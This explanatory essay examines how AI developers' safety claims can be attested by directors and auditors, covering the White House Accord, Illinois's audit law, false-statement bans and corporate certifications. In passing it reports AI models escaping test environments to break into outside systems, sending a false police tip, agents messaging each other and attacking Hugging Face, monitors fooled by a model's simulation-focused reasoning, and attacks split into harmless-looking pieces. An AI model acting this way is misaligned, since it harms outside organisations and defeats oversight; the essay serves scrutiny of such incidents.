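# Attestation of AI safety claims by company directors and external auditors

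## What AI developers report and what it means to attest to it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the company's tests and protections and can run past 200 pages. Several companies also publish a safety framework (their rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk), periodic risk reports, and accounts of things that went wrong. Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves, and outsiders have mostly had to take it on trust.

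Attestation gives outsiders better grounds for believing a claim by having a named person or firm check it against stated criteria and sign a statement of the result. It is routine in company finance, where directors sign the annual accounts and an outside audit firm gives an opinion on them. Attesting to claims about AI is newer and harder, partly because developers make several kinds of claim, and a signature gives more assurance for some kinds than for others.

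### What developers claim

An evaluation result is a score that a model obtained under stated conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives a typical example. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages, across 16 areas of its usage policy, and measured the share of replies that did not help with the harm. The share was 94.67% without a system prompt (standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's message) and 99.53% with the claude.ai website's system prompt. The model therefore gave harmful help in about 5.3% of cases in the first setting and 0.5% in the second, an elevenfold difference. Both results are correct, and Anthropic obtained both without the extra safeguards that it applies to paying customers' traffic. A reader learns very little from either figure without knowing these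 conditions. Neither figure can be compared with the 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI used a different set of requests, designed to get round the model's refusals on cybersecurity.

An incident statistic is a count over a period. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that a search of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation during what was meant to be a sealed-off hacking exercise. In August, Anthropic found transcripts that the search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude itself to review the 9.2 million that a first filter picked out, and found nothing else as severe.

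Even the count of four holds only under a particular definition. It excludes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported from its own trials of a Claude model, as well as the milder cases that Anthropic disclosed on October 9. In one of those milder cases, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July about an unsolved homicide, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

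Anthropic's response to the July incidents includes a safety measure, meaning a control that the developer says exists and works. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announces a classifier, a program that monitors test runs in real time for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Someone verifying this claim would have to check whether the classifier exists, whether it runs everywhere it should, and whether it catches what it should, and the answers can differ. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a control that existed but did not run everywhere. In one episode, contractors who had improperly obtained an access key could use one of Anthropic's most capable models for about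 two weeks with no biological filter blocking its answers. A control can also run and fail. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the July incidents, the monitors missed the worst of the three because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole environment as simulated.

### Why publication does not settle the matter

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that attestation would still be needed if companies disclosed more, for two reasons. First, many of the details that would let an outsider judge a claim are confidential, often legitimately. For example, a full account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon would be useful to that person. Second, interpreting the details that companies do publish takes expertise. Brundage and colleagues have some stake in the conclusion, since several of them work for organisations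 that test or audit AI systems, but both points are easy to confirm from the documents.

Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026) in redacted form, with a section on the scope of the redactions. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress complained that Anthropic had not given them the information they had requested about the July incidents. They also asked whether it would publish the findings of an outside review in full.

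Interpreting the 94.67% figure takes expertise. It was nearly two points below the score of Anthropic's previous release, and most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer, and Anthropic's deliberately strict grading marked such replies as failures. Whether the lower score reflects a decline in safety depends largely on whether those replies were dangerous lapses or sensible harm reduction, which someone who knows the field would have to judge from the transcripts.

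A simpler reason for doubt is that companies do not always do what they say. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from seven outside experts, found that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and this mismatch is not evidence that a published test score is false, but it is a reason not to rely on a company's word alone.

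### The parts of an attestation

A system card might contain a sentence such as "the model complied with 0.1% of harmful requests" (an invented example). Somebody has to specify six things before anyone can attest to that claim.

The assertion is the developer's own claim, and in this form it is too loose to check. A checkable version would be, "Of the 10,000 requests in our harmful-request set, the final release version of the model, without a system prompt, complied with 10." The developer is responsible for the assertion, as is an identifiable person or body within it, such as the head of safety or the board. An auditor who examines the figure does not become responsible for it. Responsibility can be less clear when contractors do the testing. The exercises in the July incidents ran in an environment belonging to an outside partner, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and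 Anthropic led to the open internet connection. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

The criteria are the written rules on what counts as a harmful request, what counts as complying, and who or what marks the replies. Changing them can greatly change the reported rate. Suppose that, besides the 10 replies that gave outright help, another 90 refused the request but then supplied useful detail, as in the injection example. If partial help counts as compliance, the same transcripts give a rate of 1%, ten times the published figure.

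The evidence would be the requests, the model's full replies, the scores, a log proving which version of the model produced the replies, and a record of any runs the developer left out of the total. The independent checker is a person or firm outside the developer with the skill to examine that evidence and no stake in the result. At present there is usually no such checker. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house.

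The last element is the intended reader. A hospital that plans to use the model with its own system prompt needs to know whether the 0.1% figure applies to that setup. An insurer may not care whether the true figure is 0.1% or 0.12%, but a regulator with a limit of 0.1% would. Auditors call an error material if its size or kind would change the reader's decision, so nobody can set materiality without first deciding who the reader is.

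### Four acts that people confuse

News reports and company announcements often use "audited", "independently tested" and "certified" interchangeably. The table shows what each act would produce for the invented sentence.

| Act | Who performs it | What they might sign |
|---|---|---|
| Director's statement | A member of the developer's board, or the whole board | "We have reviewed the evaluation and believe the 0.1% figure to be accurate." |
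| Auditor's opinion | An outside firm that examines the developer's claim | "In our opinion the developer has stated the 0.1% figure fairly under the published criteria." |
| Third-party evaluation | Outside testers who examine the model | "We sent the model 2,000 harmful requests of our own, and it complied with 6." |
| Certification of a management system | A certification body that examines the company's procedures | "The company's procedures for planning, running and reviewing its work meet the standard." |

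A director knows the company from inside and may face legal consequences for a false statement, but is vouching for their own company. The type of document in which a statement appears also matters. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, compared two statements that Anthropic made in November 2026. In the system card for its new model, the company wrote that using the model internally had not doubled the pace of its AI research, the threshold set in its safety policy. A day after the model's release, it updated its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public, which a majority of its directors must sign. In that update, it disclosed that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers both observed and expected acceleration, but someone who read only the system card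 would have come away with a different impression.

Confusing an auditor's opinion with a third-party evaluation does more harm. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as measuring the properties of a system or an organisation. They want a frontier AI audit to include both, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit warrants. The testers in the table found a compliance rate of 0.3%, while the developer reported 0.1%. Both figures could be correct, since the testers and the developer used different requests, but the testers did not verify the developer's figure.

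Outside testers' results also tend to reach the public through the developer. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks. According to Anthropic's review in the Fable 5.1 system card, one was work that its policy allows, and in the other ten the testers had split the attack into individually permissible pieces. In four of those ten, the testers got a working exploit with help from a weaker model. Anthropic's reading may well be right, but it is the developer's assertion about the evaluator's work, and an auditor would have to check it like any other assertion.

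Of the four, certification is the least directly connected to the reported number. The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. A company could be certified, follow every required procedure, and still publish a compliance rate that is off by a factor of ten because somebody used the wrong marking rule.

Some arrangements don't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of the four incidents. The investigation will run for eight weeks at first. METR has access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information. This access is similar to an auditor's, but whether the result amounts to an attestation depends on whether METR states a conclusion about Anthropic's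 published claims and which criteria it uses.

### A correct figure and a safe system

If an auditor reads all 10,000 replies and confirms that the model complied in exactly 10, the 0.1% rate is accurate for that test, but the model may still be dangerous. If users send a million harmful requests a month, a rate of 0.1% means a thousand harmful answers. The rate also doesn't measure severity, because a crude joke and a step towards a weapon each count as one failure. The test also covers only the kinds of requests that its writers thought to include.

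That last gap appeared in the July incidents. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour that severe. The company had never set its models a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Every score in its earlier system cards could still have been accurate. In a September 9 note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI made the general point that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

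A safety score can become harder to interpret as it improves. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives Anthropic's results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. An auditor could therefore confirm the 3.1% figure without learning how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

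An auditor can attest that a system is safe only if someone has first set criteria for "safe" that the auditor can check. Once the criteria are set, for example "complies with no more than 0.5% of the requests in this set", the claim is again a figure and has the same limits as any other figure.

Developers do publish overall verdicts. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from its earlier "very low". People reached the new rating by weighing evidence and arguing, not by counting anything. Outsiders can examine that kind of reasoning. METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and Anthropic released the review together with the report. But a reviewer who agrees with an argument is giving a second judgement rather than confirming a number.

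Such judgements can be wrong even when the figures reported with them are correct. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, largely because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation. After more analysis, the company concluded that the reasoning had been biased towards the belief that the situation was simulated, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. An auditor hired only to recount the 141,006 test runs would have had no reason to question the company's original interpretation.

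## The laws and pledges behind the signatures

As of December 2026, two American documents call for outside audits of frontier developers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary pledge that six companies signed on September 29, 2026, with its first deadlines on December 31. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is an Illinois statute that requires yearly audits starting in 2028. California, New York and the European Union impose other duties on developers, mainly to assess risks and publish or report what they find. Most of these duties concern whether a company has working controls and follows its own rules, and only indirectly whether a particular test score is accurate.

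### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the one-page Accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several executives who attended the meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella.

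Each signatory promises four layers of control, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and behavior, during training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls must also ensure that models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways. Second, an internal team makes sure that the controls work and that problems are fixed. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

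The phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets a company choose between an audit opinion and a third-party evaluation. Both assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company designs a monitor to cover half of its internal model use, and the monitor does so, an outside firm could truthfully report that it is operating as intended even though the other half is unmonitored.

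The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It also has no rules on who may act as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be, how to test, or whether anyone must publish the results. But the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

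The Accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed on when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

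The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the standards for judging the company's controls are due. The board committee's first review is due the same day as the standards, so it can hardly be based on a completed audit. If a company announces in early January that it has met its first deadline, readers will know that it has hired an auditor but not yet what the auditor found.

Even the auditor's job is a little unclear. According to the White House statement that CNA reported, the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". If the auditor does the monitoring, it will be running one of the controls that an independent auditor is supposed to assess. Stan's list assigns monitoring to the internal team, which fits the Accord better.

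### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. It is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden. The details below come from the Illinois General Assembly's final text of the Act.

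The Act covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The audit duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company that first passed $500 million during 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and have until about the beginning of April to comply. Like the Accord, the Act sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so the first public reports may appear well after January 2028.

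Each year the developer must hire a third party to perform "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", which covers safety frameworks. The section requires a large developer to write and publish a framework, follow it, review it at least yearly, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The same section requires a public report with each new model, summarising the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The developer must also send the state emergency management agency summaries of the risks from using its models internally, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule.

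The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. There is dispute over what those standards are for an AI audit. In a comment on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the methods and certified assessors needed for such audits do not yet exist. The Act does set some basic rules on independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may pay for the audit but may not make the payment depend on the result.

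Auditors get access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. This does much to solve the problem of confidential evidence, since auditors can read passages the public can't. But the developer may impose security rules, such as making auditors read documents on its premises or restricting note-taking and copying. Such rules make the audit harder to check, because a second auditor normally relies on the first auditor's notes to see how they reached a conclusion.

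The audit report must state whether the developer "has substantially complied" and describe and explain any material deviations, with the reasons for each. The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material". Suppose a framework requires safety tests before every release, and the developer tested 11 of its 12 new models on time and the twelfth a week late. One auditor might call that substantial compliance with a minor lapse, while another might call it a material deviation, especially if the model tested late was the most capable.

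The report must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the company has put senior people with enough authority in charge of them. This may be the most useful part for many readers, because an account of weak controls gives some warning of what could go wrong next, while a finding of compliance covers a past period. The report also lists the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest, the methods, and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed.

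The lead auditor then signs the audit report, "certifying the results of the audit". This is the only signature the Act explicitly requires, and the audit clause does not require a director or officer to sign anything. The lead auditor vouches for the audit's findings, not the developer's test results. Directors do receive some safety concerns from staff. Large developers must let employees who work on serious safety risks report concerns anonymously, and must share those reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

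Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. The copy that goes to the attorney general and the state agency is also redacted. They can ask for access to the report, but even then the developer may keep its redactions. So people outside the company and the audit firm might never read the full version, which the developer must keep for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that.

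A large developer that fails to have an audit done or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case. An unfavourable audit is not itself a violation, but it could alert the attorney general to the conduct behind it. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

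### California, New York and the European Union

DLA Piper (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the California and New York laws have no equivalent of the Illinois audit. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which legislators amended to bring it close to California's. All three laws require covered developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk.

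Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, although OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* lists "independent, objective audits" among the core elements on which all three have aligned. California's law requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state in each model's report how far outside evaluators were involved, but a company that used none could comply by reporting that.

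| Law | In force | Outside check | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
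| EU, AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Outside evaluation of models, for developers that follow the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. The second view seems more accurate for audits. A large developer that wants to do business in Illinois will need an audit, and people in any state will be able to read a report posted on its website.

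Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that make developers assess and disclose risks. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies to the most capable models and calls for qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate them, in addition to the developers' own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched in good time and could not find a qualified evaluator.

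The European evaluators test the model themselves, so they might discover that it gives dangerous help with a virus even though the developer followed every step of its framework. An Illinois auditor might instead discover that the developer of a harmless model skipped a step. Neither has to recalculate the score that the developer published.

### False statements and the good-faith exception

The state laws regulate safety claims mainly by banning false ones. Illinois bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their framework. California's law contains the same two bans, and New York's attorney general can sue over false statements.

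The ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. The figure is accurate, but the developer obtained it with an extra filter that it switches off for some customers, and did not mention this. A reader would take the figure to describe the product on sale. The omission's materiality depends on how much the filter changes the refusal rate. If the rate without it is 98.9%, few readers would care, but if it is 60%, most would.

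In both California and Illinois, the ban does not apply to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed 95% of a set of bioweapons tasks, when the true figure is 60%. If an employee altered the results to get the model released, the statement was not made in good faith. If careful checks missed a fault in the scoring program, the developer would probably be protected. The hardest case is a developer that sincerely believed the number but never read any transcripts, even though the model's score was strangely low. It acted in good faith, but a court could well find its belief unreasonable.

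The exception makes sense in a field where honest experts are often wrong, because a company penalized for every mistaken forecast would publish much less. It also means that readers can't treat a published figure as guaranteed by the developer. At most, the law gives the developer a reason to have decent grounds for a figure when publishing it. The Act contains no separate duty to correct an honest mistake, though a developer that kept repeating a figure after discovering the error could no longer claim good faith.

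A signed audit may also help the developer. If the attorney general challenged a statement about the framework, the developer could cite the auditor's finding of substantial compliance as evidence that its belief was reasonable. The strength of that evidence should depend on what the auditor had examined. For example, the audit would do little to defend the bioweapons scores if the auditor had never looked at them.

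The ban covers a narrow subject, catastrophic risk, which the Illinois General Assembly defined as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An inflated refusal rate for questions about illegal drugs would normally fall outside the ban, however many people relied on it. Consumer protection or securities law might still apply, since the Act leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place.

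There is also a gap for smaller companies, because the first ban applies to every frontier developer but the civil penalties apply only to large ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. The maximum penalty for large developers is modest. A first penalty of $1 million would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a smaller share for a larger company. In Europe, a developer can be liable for giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information, and the maximum penalty rises with turnover. It would be €300 million for a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion.

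The Illinois and New York laws do not take effect until January 1, 2027, so nobody can have paid a penalty under either one yet. Courts in those states have also had no chance to decide how much checking makes a safety claim "reasonable" under these laws. The Illinois ban on false statements has no later starting date of its own, so it should apply a year before the first audits.

### What compliance covers

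A compliance audit depends heavily on what the developer has promised. The Illinois Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protections against catastrophic risk, and the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and it sets the thresholds itself.

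Suppose one company promises to add strong safeguards to any model that can complete 20% of a set of bioweapons tasks, and another sets its threshold at 80%. Each then releases a model that scores 50%, without the safeguards. An auditor would have to report that the first company broke its framework and that the second, which promised less, complied with its own. A reader who saw only the auditors' conclusions would think the second company safer, even though the two models are equally capable and equally unprotected.

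The same rule gives a company some reason to keep its promises vague, or to loosen any it would otherwise break. The Act limits this by requiring the developer to publish and justify any material change. Outsiders can then criticise the change, and they may learn more from comparing this year's framework with last year's than from the auditor's finding.

Suppose next that both companies use the 20% threshold, but a scoring fault at one of them caused it to report 15% when the true result was 50%. An auditor who checks the procedure will correctly find that the company ran the test on time, compared the score with the threshold, and had the right person approve the release. To find the fault, the auditor would have to rescore some of the model's answers, which the Act does not expressly require.

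The wording could still bring test scores into the audit in two ways. The model report must summarise the results of the developer's risk assessments, and a wrong number is arguably not a summary of the results. The ban on false statements is also in the section whose requirements the auditor has to check. An auditor who took that literally would have to ask whether the company's main claims about catastrophic risk were true, or at least reasonable. An auditor on a tight budget might ask only whether the company had a procedure for approving such claims. The text seems to permit both approaches, so readers will need to check the methods section of each audit report to see which one the auditor took.

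Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. This duty is in a different section from the audit clause, which covers only "this Section". Read strictly, the clause requires an auditor to check that the framework deals with identifying and responding to incidents, but not that the company reported every one.

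However, the Act's drafters evidently thought that their own audit covered incident reports. Another part of the Act lets developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state agency has designated it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits of both catastrophic risk assessments and critical safety incident reporting, at least broadly equivalent to those "required by this Act". The Accord could not serve as the federal substitute in its present form, because it imposes no requirements.

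## What directors and officers can sign

The Illinois Act requires the lead auditor to sign, but it requires no equivalent signature from the company's directors. Directors may still have to vouch for a safety claim, because investors or customers may want someone at the top of the company to answer for it, or a later law may require it. But directors don't run tests. An outside director might attend a handful of meetings a year, and could not tell from a log file whether the right version of a model had produced the replies. That director can sign truthfully only if the people with first-hand knowledge of each part have already signed for it.

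### How a signature is built from below

Suppose a company claims that its model complied with 10 of 10,000 harmful requests. The employee who ran the evaluation, the test owner, signs a test record that gives the exact model version, the settings, the marking rules, the result, and every run that the team started but left out. The test owner can speak with confidence only about that test.

A risk officer then collects the records, perhaps 40 for a major release, and writes a risk report. The report adds judgements that no test owner could make alone, for example that a weak result on refusals matters less because a separate filter blocks most of the same requests. The officer signs for those judgements and for the report's completeness, and attaches a list of unresolved problems.

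Internal audit is a team that checks the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. Its auditors should next work back from the risk report to the logs to find figures that have no support, such as a reported 10 failures where the log shows 100. They should also work forward from the logs to the report to find failed tests that nobody mentioned. If they skip the forward search, they could approve a report in which every figure is accurate but the worst result is missing. They send the board a memo on what they checked, what they found and what they could not see.

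A board committee reads the report and the memo and questions the people who wrote them. Its minutes record the questions, the answers and any conditions it sets. The full board then passes a resolution and signs a statement. The directors are attesting to things they know, namely that they received certain evidence, that the people responsible vouched for it, and that they still believed the claim after questioning those people.

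Important details can be lost along this chain without anyone lying. Suppose a test owner writes that a monitor missed 3 of 20 staged escape attempts, including the most dangerous one. This becomes "the monitor caught 85% of attempts" in the risk report, and "monitoring is performing well" on the slide for the board. The directors never learn that the monitor missed the most dangerous attempt. One simple remedy is to give the committee the test owners' own unedited list of failures along with the summary.

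Some failures never enter the chain. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reconstructs the earlier warnings. In May, a team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, which had already made the attack public by then.

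It is not publicly known whether the safety committee of OpenAI's board had heard about any of the earlier failures. If it had not, its members could have sincerely signed a statement in early July that the company's containment was working.

A launch date can also leave too little time to complete the chain. If testing ends on a Thursday for a Monday release, internal audit has no time to trace anything, and the committee must either approve what it has or cause an expensive delay. A record of delaying releases is therefore some evidence that the chain works. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, testified during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other releases. Kolter reported no pushback, though Not For Private Gain notes that outsiders don't know when or why the committee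 stepped in.

### Certifications already in use

Other fields have required senior people to sign for things they could not personally check. The American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires two such certifications, in sections 302 and 906. New York's financial regulator requires one for cybersecurity under 23 NYCRR 500.17. Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code calls for a declaration from the boards of listed companies about their controls.

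| Rule | Who signs | What they state | Consequence if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302 | Chief executive and finance chief, every quarter and year | To their knowledge, the company's report has no material untruth or omission; they are responsible for its controls and have evaluated them | Civil action by the securities regulator |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | The same two officers | The report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison if they knew it was false; $5 million and 20 years if wilful |
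| 23 NYCRR 500.17 | Highest-ranking executive and head of information security, every year | The company materially complied with the cybersecurity rules, or it did not, with details | Penalties from the regulator |
| UK Code, Provision 29 | The board, in the annual report | Whether material controls were effective at the balance sheet date, and which were not | None specific; companies may depart from the Code if they explain why |

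An officer can keep a statement made "to my knowledge" true by not asking questions. Section 302 addresses this by also requiring officers to state that they have designed controls to bring material information to their attention. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud, however small, by employees with a significant role in those controls. Many companies responded by having division heads sign internal certifications before the chief executive signs, forming the same kind of chain as the one above. A developer could ask its head of safety to state that the board committee has been told of every case in which someone altered or concealed a test result, even where it changed no conclusion.

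The New York rule is perhaps the closest model for AI safety. One of its two signatories is the person who runs the technical work, and the company must keep the supporting records for five years. If the company fell materially short, the signatories sign an acknowledgement instead of certifying compliance. The acknowledgement identifies the requirements the company missed and either gives a timetable for fixing the failures or confirms that the company has already fixed them.

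Provision 29 covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones. It applies only to financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2026, so the first declarations are due in 2027. The declaration also covers only a single date, so the board could declare a control effective on December 31 even if it failed in March and engineers didn't repair it until November. That would be a poor design for an AI developer, because a monitor might be off during the two weeks when it was most needed and still be declared effective at year-end.

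Sarbanes-Oxley will soon apply to some AI developers, although none of these rules was written for them. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to do so in 2027 or sooner. Once a company is listed in the United States, its chief executive and finance chief must sign both certifications. Section 302 would then cover a materially false safety claim in the annual report, but not one that appeared only in a system card.

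### Whether certification changed conduct

The evidence comes mostly from Sarbanes-Oxley, and it is mixed. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) examined the summer of 2002, when the securities regulator ordered the heads of large companies to swear to their accounts. Investors barely reacted to whether a company's head had certified. But Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the share prices of bank holding companies did rise on certification. One plausible reason is that outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans, a difficulty they also face with AI developers.

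Share prices reflect what investors believed, but two studies examined what companies did. Weili Ge and Sarah McVay (2005) identified 261 companies that disclosed material weaknesses in their controls after the Act took effect, so some signatories were looking for problems and reporting them. However, Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after 2002 companies did less to inflate their profits through accounting choices but more by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research spending to meet a target. The Act introduced other reforms at the same time, including a new regulator for auditors, so neither study can isolate the effect of the signatures.

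An AI company would make a similar substitution if it stopped rounding its scores favourably and started choosing easier tests. Its scores would then all be accurate, and a certificate covering only the scores would be true.

False certification can be punished, but the most senior executives do not always face penalties. HealthSouth, an American hospital company, was an early test of Sarbanes-Oxley. Its former finance chief, Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification and went to prison. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud, and a jury acquitted him on all counts in 2005. In a later civil case, a judge found him responsible and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. In 2021, New York's regulator imposed a $3 million fine on National Securities Corporation itself, which had certified compliance for 2019 without fully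 introducing multi-factor authentication, the extra login step that the rules required.

### The duty to oversee safety in Delaware

Directors of a Delaware company can be liable for poor oversight even if they never sign a safety statement. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, which must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The duty of oversight is named after the 1996 *Caremark* case, and shareholders rarely prove a breach. They have to show bad faith, meaning that directors made no real effort to set up a system for learning about problems, or set one up and then consciously ignored it.

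*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave the duty more force. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to its products. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety, and no rule requiring managers to pass such reports on. The company argued that it followed food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough for a "mission critical" risk and allowed the shareholders' case to proceed.

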